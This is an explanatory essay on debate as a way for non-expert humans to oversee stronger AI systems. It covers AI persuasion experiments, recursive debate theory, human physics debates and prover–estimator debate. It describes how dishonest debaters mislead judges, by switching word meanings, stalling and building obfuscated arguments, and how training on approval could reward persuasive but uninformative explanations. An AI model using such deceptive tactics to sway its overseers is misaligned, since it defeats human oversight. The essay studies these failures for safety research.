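In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems whose only task was to change people's minds. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first experiment, each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

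The volume of text seems to explain most of the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned were about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.

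The participants were not learning reliably, since their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' suspicion that the persuader had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test what participants knew afterwards, and they did not randomize accuracy, so these are only associations. But they are a good reason not to treat a judge's sense of having learned as evidence that an explanation was true.

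Most of the AI's persuasive effect also faded. Among participants contacted again, typically ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge usually gives a verdict right after an explanation, when the effect is strongest.

Policy questions, unlike physics questions, have no agreed correct answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. The conversations also had no opponent arguing the other side, as a debate would. They most resemble consultancy with an adviser who always argues for a position.

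### Rewarding approval and rewarding learning

These results suggest what would happen if developers trained an AI system to explain things to judges. Suppose a judge reads an explanation, rates it, and later takes a test without help. Training on ratings favours the explanation that judges rate highest, while training on test results favours the one that leads to the highest scores. The two kinds of training produce the same behaviour only if the same explanation does best on both measures.

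In the experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, students felt they learned more from lectures but scored higher on tests after solving problems. An AI system rewarded for how much those students felt they had learned would therefore learn to lecture. Rewarding it for their test scores instead would train it to make them solve problems.

Longer explanations can also raise *A* without raising *T*. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, they made participants more confident but no more discerning. Making many claims can have the same effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the claims do not have to be accurate. Kestin had to tell his tutor to be brief and to withhold the solution. His experiment did not investigate why ChatGPT was long-winded, though training that rewarded approval may be the cause.

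Approval and learning do not always conflict. The Harvard students preferred the tutor that taught them more, and Gallegos found that advice on how to use the chatbot better raised both exam scores and students' opinion of it. Effortful learning can be enjoyable when it is well designed, especially if students work at their own pace and get quick feedback. In both studies, though, a person had chosen the teaching method because it was supposed to help students learn. Kestin based his instructions on teaching research that had already used test scores to show what works. Training on approval doesn't check for learning, so it would reward a method that judges enjoy just as much if they learned little from it.

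No experiment covered here directly compared rewarding a model for judges' ratings with rewarding it for their later test scores. Researchers would need to train one copy of a model on each reward, give new judges both kinds of explanation, and measure the judges' confidence, knowledge and verdicts. Until someone does this, the claim that training on ratings would produce convincing but uninformative explanations is an inference from studies of people.

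Rewarding test scores requires someone to write the test and know the answers. Kestin could do that for surface tension, but nobody could do it independently for a concept that only the AI system understands. A system that wrote its own test could also score well by teaching something false, just as the German students who watched the misconception video got better at giving the wrong answers it taught.

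## Can a judge decide correctly without learning the concepts?

The evidence on whether a judge can learn new concepts in ten minutes is discouraging. But many supporters of debate don't expect the judge to learn much. They want the debaters to turn a hard question into a small one that the judge can already answer.

### How recursion spares the judge

One debater makes a claim and lists simpler claims that together would establish it. The opponent must say that one of these is false, or deny that they together establish the original claim. The judge sets the undisputed claims aside. The debater then supports the disputed claim with still simpler ones, and they repeat this until they disagree about something the judge can check directly. Whoever is right about that last claim wins the whole debate.

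In the ice cube debate, the system arguing that the water level stays the same might make three claims: a floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water, the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, and ice keeps its weight when it melts. If the opponent disputes the claim about melting or the one about floating, the judge can check it without understanding buoyancy. To check the claim about melting, the judge can weigh a sealed jar of ice before and after it melts. To check the claim about floating, the judge can lower the cube into a jug filled to the brim and weigh the water that spills out.

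The opponent can also attack the step from the three claims to the conclusion. A judge who confuses weight with volume may not see why that step holds, in which case the debaters have to split it too.

Suppose each claim rests on three simpler ones and the argument goes five levels deep. The bottom level then has

3⁵ = 243 claims,

and all five levels together have 363. But the debaters follow only one of the three claims at each level, so the judge sees 3 × 5 = 15 statements and rules on one. With ten levels, the bottom would have 59,049 claims and the judge would see 30.

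Ruling once also gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. A judge who assessed all 243 claims, with a 99 percent chance of being right about each, would get them all right only about 9 percent of the time if the mistakes were independent. A single ruling at the same accuracy is wrong 1 percent of the time. But the result then depends on the debaters choosing the right path, and an honest debater who attacks the wrong claim will lose a debate it should have won. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the game of Go, in which the full reason for a good move is the tree of all possible continuations, but one game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree.

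### The analogy with complexity theory

An example from Irving and colleagues shows the method at its best. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one debater, Alice, says seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. She gives four for 0 to 7, which is correct, and three for 8 to 15, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half. Alice divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second group. Alice then claims one prime in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15. Bob points to the last pair, and Alice has to name 15 as the prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob.

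The judge has checked that Alice's numbers add up and has tested one number out of 16. Each split halves the range, so 100 splits would narrow all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ (more than a million trillion trillion) to one.

Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed timetable. With two debaters who take polynomially many turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes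 perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras object in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. Later work extends similar guarantees to debaters with limited computing power. Irving and colleagues themselves call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

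The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a long logical computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify Bob's step, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and three more for the step's two inputs and its result, for a total of 23 bits to settle the debate.

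But the judge still has to know how a single step works, for example that AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. A judge of the debate about primes has to know what a prime is. In mathematics and computer-checked proofs, every step follows a fixed rule, so an argument can always be broken down into steps that a judge who knows the rules can check. There is no such guarantee for an argument about physics. The theorem assumes that the judge can assess every claim at the lowest level of the argument, which may not be true when the judge lacks the concepts.

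### The box that never runs down

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and the blogger bhauth argued online about a hypothetical case that bhauth proposed. An employee debates an inventor in front of the employee's boss. The inventor has a large box that supposedly produces electricity endlessly. The employee objects that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss has never encountered this category of machine or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something into the box, it runs, and the boss is impressed. If they debate whether anything can produce energy endlessly, the inventor can point to the sun, which won't burn out soon enough to settle the question.

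Shah replies that debate is meant to produce good rulings on claims, not to make the judge understand them. The employee could at least argue that the demonstration shows only that the box produces some electricity, as a box with a hidden battery would. The debaters could also keep splitting the claim until they disagree about the result of an experiment the boss can run, such as whether the box will still power a heater after a month, which the boss could find out just by waiting.

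Shah adds that the two debaters are meant to be copies of one AI system with the same information, so the honest debater should know how the trick works. It can also cross-examine its opponent by questioning a copy that doesn't remember the debate. If that copy says perpetual motion is impossible, the inventor's side has contradicted itself. Shah concedes that splitting may fail when an argument is so tangled that neither debater can find its flaw.

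bhauth doubts that a practical number of experiments could support the general claim. A test of one box tells the boss little about the next. To rule out all such machines, someone needs abstractions such as potential energy and entropy, and the boss has neither. Without them, the boss would have to consider every type of machine separately.

Shah then sketches a possible argument. Energy cannot be created or destroyed, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no infinite source of energy, so it cannot produce electricity forever. If the inventor disputes the conservation of energy, the employee can say that the results of many scientific tests strongly favour it and that scientists overwhelmingly accept it. bhauth replies that these claims still contain the words "energy" and "conservation", and asks what happens if the boss wants to know what they mean and nobody can explain them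 to him.

Shah's argument about scientific tests is effective because it turns a gap in the boss's concepts into a gap in information. The boss can check the claim "Scientists have tested this law many times" against records without knowing what energy is, but only if the records exist and the boss trusts the people who kept them. Shah accepts that a superhuman AI might know many things that no trusted authority accepts. He thinks a larger debate would probably still succeed, but finds it harder to describe how it would go.

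The claim that the box has no infinite source of energy is harder to settle from records, because the boss has to know what counts as a source. bhauth also says that the law as Shah states it isn't strictly correct, since Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² relates energy to mass. The law holds if mass counts as a form of energy. A boss who has learned only the simple version could wrongly reject a nuclear reactor, whose fuel loses a little mass as it releases energy.

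### Universality and unlimited time

bhauth insists on a judge who can never understand the concepts, and Shah replies that debate doesn't need to work for such a judge. He doesn't expect the gap to be so large that a judge would fail to understand even with unlimited time and explanation from the debaters. bhauth thinks such gaps already exist between people, with one about every 35 IQ points, but gives no evidence for the figure. Shah points out that human arguments are far shorter than the ones he has in mind. People who argue also usually try to make each other understand their whole position, which debate does not require.

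Shah's defence relies on an assumption called universality. Roughly, it holds that no reasoning that works is forever beyond people, provided that a large enough team can divide it up. Paul Christiano tries to make the idea precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. He compares a question-answering system, such as a debate with a human judge, with any other computation of similar power. The system is universal if an observer who knew what both of them believed would always side with the system. In symbols,

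*E*[*X* | *Φ*] = *E*[*E*₁[*X*] | *Φ*].

Here *X* is any quantity, *E*₁[*X*] is the system's estimate of it, *E* is the observer's expectation, and *Φ* is whatever the observer has learned about the system's estimates and the computation's. If the debate puts the chance of rain at 70 percent and the computation puts it at 20 percent, the observer also puts it at 70 percent, because the system's estimate already takes account of all the useful information in the computation.

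The difficult case is a program that a computer finds by trying many programs and keeping one that predicts past data well. People may not know why it works, but its success is a reason to trust it, so a universal system can't ignore it. Christiano suggests that if the program reasons from a few unfamiliar principles, a team can work out how well those principles would have predicted the past data. If they do very well, the team has reason to believe them and can then follow the program's deductions. A judge could therefore accept a strange new principle because it predicts well, without finding it intuitive.

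Christiano doesn't think a system would be universal if the people in it had to deal with anything an AI might show them, because complicated inputs could lead them to behave badly. He would limit each person to inputs they can handle reasonably, while leaving enough variety for the team to work out anything. But a person who sees only small inputs may be unable to use knowledge that depends on seeing a larger whole.

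Universality, even if true, doesn't imply that a judge can understand a new concept in ten minutes. With unlimited time, a judge could take an interactive physics course and then several more. Shah's reply therefore answers bhauth's extreme case, but leaves open how much explanation a disputed claim needs and whether providing that much is practical.

Shah would also keep the gap between debaters and judge small by using AI systems that people already trust to help supervise slightly stronger ones. Early evidence from AI judges supports this. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the judge's ability was above a threshold. bhauth is sceptical of small steps too, because he expects that as a model's ability gradually increases, the way it thinks will sometimes change suddenly.

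### Trials of factored cognition

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve complex thinking tasks by splitting them into small tasks that make sense on their own. The research nonprofit Ought tested it with people before language models were good enough to take part.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a trial in late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each player had ten minutes with a puzzle, the code so far and a shared page of notes, and then passed everything to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The group spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One puzzle passed through 41 players, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

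One player recalled making the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the whole puzzle. Finding a mistake often required that understanding. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced and spread thinly across the puzzles, and that nobody rigorously compared them with people working alone.

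A later trial came closer to debate. Ought (2020) asked people to judge claims about film reviews they had not read. An expert who had read the review made a claim that was clearly true or clearly false and supported it with simpler claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and Ought counted the claim as true only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

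Judges who saw no evidence performed at chance on 49 claims. With two levels of argument, the method classified 69 percent of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the thresholds for these figures after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to between 55 and 67 percent under other reasonable settings. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims even when they were false.

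Judges accepted nine false claims under one of these settings, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Each supporting claim sounded relevant, and the judges missed the leap to the conclusion. The opposing expert could only quote from the review, so they couldn't point out the leap, as a debater who can argue freely could.

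These judges lacked information, not concepts, since anyone can understand what it means to like a film. Ought hoped that judges would eventually check experts' arguments in fields entirely unfamiliar to them, but this trial did not test that.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such results were predictable. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he argues that people are bad at splitting hard problems. In his example, a business owner working with a lawyer usually produces a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law, because the owner doesn't know which wishes matter legally and the lawyer doesn't know which legal details matter to the business. He accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show, but argues that a plan for supervising AI has to split nearly everything, and one part that can't be split well could ruin the result. An engineer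 commented on the essay that members of his teams had to keep explaining things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm.

Shah replied to Wentworth too, arguing that companies suffer from conflicting interests, while copies of one AI system could share a goal and reuse the same carefully designed way of working together. He had also predicted that the relay would go badly because he thought ten minutes was too short to explain a hard problem to someone else, and he was more hopeful about 30 minutes. Wentworth answered that even small companies whose employees share a goal have trouble coordinating. He also expects the most catchy arguments to spread through a large group of people, whether or not they are correct.

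Debate avoids part of Wentworth's objection because the judge doesn't have to split the problem. The relay players had to find a solution and divide the work at the same time, whereas a debater can work out the whole answer and then divide the argument for it. But the contract example still applies to judging. If an argument's strength depends on how its parts fit together, a judge who sees one part at a time can fail to recognize a good argument or miss the flaw in a bad one.

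### Who learns in a theory of debate

The PSPACE theorem also leaves out how the debaters learn what convinces the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. They think an AI's advantage over people will more likely come from facts it has learned about the world than from computing power.

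In their model, however, only the debaters learn. The judge follows a fixed rule that turns a question and a debate into a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible rules but not which one the judge follows. They get one verdict per question and use these verdicts to try to learn the judge's rule and, through it, the correct answers, which they are never told. Because the judge's rule stays the same across debates, the model cannot describe a judge who learns a concept along the way.

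Wrong verdicts can multiply the debaters' mistakes. Let *d* be the number of wrong answers that the best debaters may give before they have learned enough, if every verdict follows the judge's rule. Lechner and colleagues prove that if *k* verdicts depart from the rule, the number of wrong answers in some cases grows in proportion to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus a term that matters less as *k* grows. Lechner and colleagues constructed their cases for the proof, so wrong verdicts may do less harm in real debates. They also found a case in which opposing debaters could be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperated to learn the judge's rule made at most one mistake.

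### Approval without comprehension

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) criticises oversight that asks human supervisors only to approve or reject an AI system's work, because they can do that without understanding it. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval that the supervisor would have given whatever the content. He proposes that every important decision come with its reason and the condition under which it would have gone the other way.

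Lumbroso distinguishes reasons another person can read, reasons a person can challenge because they state what would overturn them, and reasons a person can check against what the system does. He once had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. He could check whether the app did what he wanted, but could only read and challenge the reasons for the code. He offers this and his other examples as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

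He also proposes a test in which someone who took no part in the work reads the record of a decision and predicts whether a particular modification to the task would change the decision. The researchers then check the prediction by giving the AI system the task with and without the modification.

A layperson could use the same idea in the ice cube debate by asking what would happen to the water level if the ice held a stone instead of a bubble. The debater who reasons from weight has to predict that the level falls, because the stone pushes aside its own weight of water while the cube floats but only its own volume after it sinks. The debater who says the bubble's room disappears has to predict that the level stays the same, because the stone takes up as much room after the ice melts as before. A judge with a freezer and a narrow glass can find out who is right without learning about buoyancy.

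The stone experiment tests the debaters' reasons against the world. Lumbroso's own test compares a record only with the AI system's behaviour, and he notes that a correct prediction does not show that the system's premises are true.

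## What happened when laypeople judged debates about physics?

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested debate with a real concept gap between debaters and judges. People who knew physics well argued about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems ranging from mechanics to relativity, and people who knew little physics picked the winner. The puzzles, including the one about the ice cube with the air bubble, require a careful grasp of physical concepts but hardly any mathematics. Before settling on physics, the researchers tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in quotations.

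In each debate, one debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers set a high target, more than 90 percent correct verdicts within ten minutes, because they wanted honesty to have an advantage that was obvious without statistics. The high target also let them work quickly, since a few failures were enough to show that a method fell short.

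The write-ups report few accuracy figures. Beth Barnes and colleagues describe how debates failed, but not how many they ran or how often the judges were right. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Barnes later told Daniel Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The work is useful mostly for its detail on how judges went wrong.

### Questions and judges

The researchers looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters understood thoroughly, and that one simple argument wouldn't settle. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos showed what the springs do, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. A debate about it would have tested whether the judge trusted the videos rather than whether they could follow an explanation.

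Finding judges was harder than the researchers expected, because online workers tended to rush or reason carelessly. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the screening test they introduced, which accepted people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges reasoned well but had gaps in their physics, so a wrong verdict was more likely to come from a missing concept than from carelessness.

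### Debates without rules

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Barnes and colleagues planned to compare judges who read these debates with people who had seen either no argument or only one explanation of a right or wrong answer. They dropped this plan after very able, motivated judges, who could interact with the debaters, spent about an hour on a debate and still didn't reliably find the right answer. That is six times the later limit, but much less than the weeks physics students spend on force.

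The dishonest debater kept steering the discussion away from the flaw in their own argument. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places. It would, because only the total weight matters. The dishonest debater asked in reply what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Anyone who understands floating can see that this was stalling, but a judge who doesn't may take it for a sensible request for clarification.

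Dishonest debaters also did well when they decided how to set up the problem. They divided it in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Knowing what to include is part of understanding a concept, as with entropy and the water in the freezer.

Barnes doubts that closer reading would have helped the judges. She asked Filan to imagine someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand at all. Each physicist says the other has made a mistake, and the listener cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into.

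### Structured rounds

The researchers responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters, or roughly 40 words. They write at the same time, so neither can take control by going first. Each debater then objects to the other's claims or to how they fit together, and their opponent concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

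The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a maximum depth. The judge then rules mainly on the last round, and that ruling decides the whole debate. By August 2020, judges had five minutes for the final round. That month, Barnes asked for volunteers to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters.

The researchers told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. A claim that both debaters accept therefore counts as true, and a single proven lie settles the debate. Catching a debater in a lie usually requires less knowledge of physics than weighing two whole arguments.

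The judge would also only be guessing which objection to pursue, so a later rule lets a debater choose by giving up a small part of their score. This lets the judge benefit from the debaters' knowledge of physics without having to share it. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because exposing the mistake recovers the lost points. A dishonest debater who uses the rule to search a sound argument never finds a mistake and keeps losing points.

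### What "the iceberg's displacement" means

The 40-word rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a debater can't define an unfamiliar concept precisely in so few words. The main example comes from a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, which is easier to follow once the physics is explained.

Suppose the iceberg floats in a tub that is full to the brim. It contains 90 kilograms of ice and, below the waterline, a sealed 20-litre bubble of air that weighs almost nothing. Ice weighs about 0.9 kilograms per litre, so the ice takes up 100 litres and the whole iceberg 120. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and a litre of water weighs 1 kilogram, so the volume of the iceberg below the waterline is

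*V* = 90 / 1 = 90 litres.

Of these 90 litres, 70 are ice and 20 are air. The other 30 litres of ice are above the water.

Now the ice cracks below the waterline, the air bubbles out, and water from the tub flows in. The ice still weighs 90 kilograms, but without the air it has to push aside 90 litres of water by itself, so it sinks until 90 of its 100 litres are below the surface. The water level depends on the total volume of ice and air below the surface, which is still 90 litres, so the level stays the same. When the ice melts, it becomes 90 litres of water and exactly fills the space it took up below the surface, so nothing spills at any stage.

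A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Whether each of these two steps is true depends on what "the iceberg's displacement" means.

| Meaning | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes | "The displacement increases" | "If it increases, the water spills" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice below the waterline | 70 litres | 90 litres | True | False |
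| The ice and air below the waterline | 90 litres | 90 litres | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both steps true. But if the honest debater attacks one step, the dishonest debater can switch to the meaning that makes that step true. The judge, who concentrates on the last round, then sees a correct defence of that step and may not notice that the other step needs a different meaning.

Barnes and colleagues list further meanings. The iceberg displaces air as well as water, and "weight" can mean either the pull of gravity or that pull minus the small upward push of the surrounding air. For the 30 litres of ice above the water, the difference is only about 36 grams, but a debater trying to avoid conceding could still bring it up.

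A physicist notices the switch because she knows that the water level depends on the ice and the air together. A judge who is just learning what displacement is uses the same word for both quantities. "The ice sinks lower" sounds like a good reason for the water to rise, and seeing why it isn't takes the same understanding needed to solve the original puzzle. The judge also can't rule against whoever is unclear, because with so little space the honest debater will be ambiguous too. Barnes and colleagues consider volume and displacement fairly easy for judges and expect much more trouble with less familiar concepts.

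### Cross-examination

To stop debaters from changing what their claims meant, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent wrote a claim. The copy has no information about which step will be attacked, so it can't tailor the claim's meaning to defend that step.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. An evasive answer is also useful, because the judge can see that the opponent won't commit to a meaning. The questioning happens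 outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it.

Developers can copy an AI debater for cross-examination but can't copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for use in human debates. The first was to return to the disputed claim whenever an answer surprised the opponent, settle its meaning, and replay the debate from there. The second was to give each debater a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate and would answer the same question. They hadn't tried the second method when they published their account. They found cross-examination promising in several examples but don't report how much it improved verdicts.

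Cross-examination helps judges who lack a concept, because they can recognise a contradiction without knowing any physics. But if the dishonest debater sticks to one meaning, the judge still has to see that one of the steps is false. For example, if the debater insists that the water spills because more ice is now below the surface, the judge has to realise that the extra ice takes up only as much room as the escaped air did. Cross-examination establishes which claim the debaters disagree about, but the judge may still need the concept to rule on it.

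### Short arguments for experts, long ones for laypeople

Barnes and Christiano thought their rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but they found another problem that new rules did not solve. An argument that is short because it uses an expert's concepts can become very long for someone who lacks them.

For a physicist, the argument that melting leaves the water level unchanged takes about three steps. The first is Archimedes' principle, which a layperson may want explained. Take an upright block with a base of area *A* that reaches a depth *h*. If water has density *ρ* and *g* is the strength of gravity, the pressure at the base is higher than at the surface by *ρgh*. The extra pressure pushes the block upwards with a force

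*F* = *ρghA* = *ρgV*,

where *V* = *hA* is the volume below the surface. This force equals the weight of the water that would fill that volume.

A sceptical judge could then ask what pressure is, why it increases with depth, why it pushes up as well as down, and why the result also holds for an irregular iceberg with a hole in it. Each answer needs its own support, whereas the physicist uses the principle as a single idea.

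Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of the puzzles as trees of claims. Two of the trees had around 30 claims each before they were half complete. The judge would often have to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side on a claim at the end of a branch, and Barnes and Christiano think this is probably unreasonable to expect. In a puzzle about three icebergs, they expected the honest debater to lose if the debate ended on one particular claim. To avoid that, the honest debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

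Small doubts add up over so many steps. If an argument has 30 steps, each 99 percent likely to be sound and independent of the others, the probability that they are all sound is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If each step is 99 percent likely to be correct and mistakes are independent, the probability that all three of the physicist's steps are correct is about 0.97. For 30 steps, it is about 0.74. To be 99 percent sure of all 30 steps, the judge would need each to be about 99.97 percent reliable, or one mistake in roughly 3,000 steps. The probability for 30 steps can be higher than 0.74 if mistakes tend to occur together, for example because several steps share an assumption, and it falls to 0.70 if they never occur together.

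Experts also rely on experience they can't turn into steps. One debater may have found that a certain kind of problem is easier to solve using energy than using forces, and another may say the opposite. Neither can prove their claim to a layperson without going through all the problems they have ever solved. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are justifiably 90 percent confident in many more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with steps a layperson can check.

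### When nobody can find the flaw

Recursive debate relies on the opponent to lead the judge to the false step. But both debaters may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument, even when they know its conclusion is wrong. The judge then can't tell the argument from a sound one, because in both cases nobody has found a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. They conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. If one of 30 steps is false, for example, checking ten at random finds it only a third of the time. They believe many important decisions can't be supported by either kind of argument.

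Barnes ran into a version of the problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, the water from both must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. This argument is short for anyone who accepts conservation of energy, but it would mean little to the boss in bhauth's story. A rival argument relied on the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

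There is little evidence that this happens often. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment and that other people needn't be convinced. When a reader of the December 2020 report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that nobody had tested this systematically. She also thought that someone who knows mechanics might sense that an argument takes an unnatural route. But that sense comes from having solved many problems, so it is hard to justify to a layperson.

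To make use of such experience, the researchers considered a method they call imitative generalization. An AI system writes a guide to what it has learned from its data, and people, helped by other AI systems, assess how plausible the guide is and how well it fits known examples. Barnes gives the example of people who know nothing about dog breeds and have to label photographs. If every known photograph of a husky has snow in it, a guide that defines a husky by the snow fits the examples perfectly, but people would still find it less plausible than one that describes a fluffy, wolf-like dog. They can tell because they already know roughly what animals are, but a layperson may have no such background for an unfamiliar part of physics. Barnes said the researchers didn't yet have a practical version of the method.

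### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reply. In its method, the opponent only has to express the right amount of doubt, instead of having to find the flaw.

Alice, the prover, supports her answer with several simpler claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one small enough for a human judge to decide. Alice earns points when Bob's estimates turn out to be wrong in the direction she predicted.

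Suppose Bob believes that one of Alice's ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. If Alice can't locate the flaw either, she can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong, so she gains almost nothing from her false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with a comparable amount of computing. Three of the current authors found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of the paper's first version.

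Doubt can also defeat a true answer. If Alice's argument has 30 steps that must all hold, and Bob gives each an independent 3 percent chance of being false, the probability of the whole argument falls to about 40 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to find a stable argument, one in which small errors in the supporting claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If *ε* is the highest chance of error in any one supporting claim, then

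chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρε*,

and a small *ρ* means a stable argument.

In their example, two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones:

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

So even in the worst case, the conclusion is certain to change only when each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, which gives *ρ* = 4. For an argument with 30 steps that must all hold, *ρ* = 30, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step can add up to a 30 percent chance that the conclusion fails.

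The difference between 4 and 30 matters a great deal in practice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same kind of problem, in which Bob picks claims at random with suitable probabilities. If Alice's answer is false, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false claim at each level. Over three levels, that is 1 in 64 for *ρ* = 4 but only 1 in 27,000 for *ρ* = 30. A three-level argument with 30 claims at each split also has 27,000 claims at the bottom, so the debate would be no less work than checking them all. Bob can also win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive, for example if she says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her and a single mistake would reverse the majority.

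An unstable argument for a true answer loses under these rules, even if every step is correct. This is cautious, but it could rule out much of what an expert knows. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the method doesn't solve the examples in her original report. She objected that it excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step. But she accepted that the honest debaters in the physics debates may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

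The only attempt at training covered here was discouraging, though very small. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model to play both roles on reading comprehension questions, without human judges. The honest behaviour that the theory predicts did not emerge.

### The judge in the theory

Prover–estimator debate doesn't address the judge's missing concepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and their proofs treat its answers as correct. If a judge wrongly believes that more ice below the surface always raises the water level, the oracle gives that answer every time, and training rewards debaters for agreeing with it.

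Stability limits the damage from small chances of error in each claim, but it offers little protection against a misconception, which can make the judge almost certain to be wrong about every claim that involves it. A reader raised a similar worry with Brown-Cohen and Irving, asking what happens if people have a systematic bias. Irving answered that such a bias can cause failure even when people judge every branch of the full argument. He called this a big issue that needs more work and suggested that some methods might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

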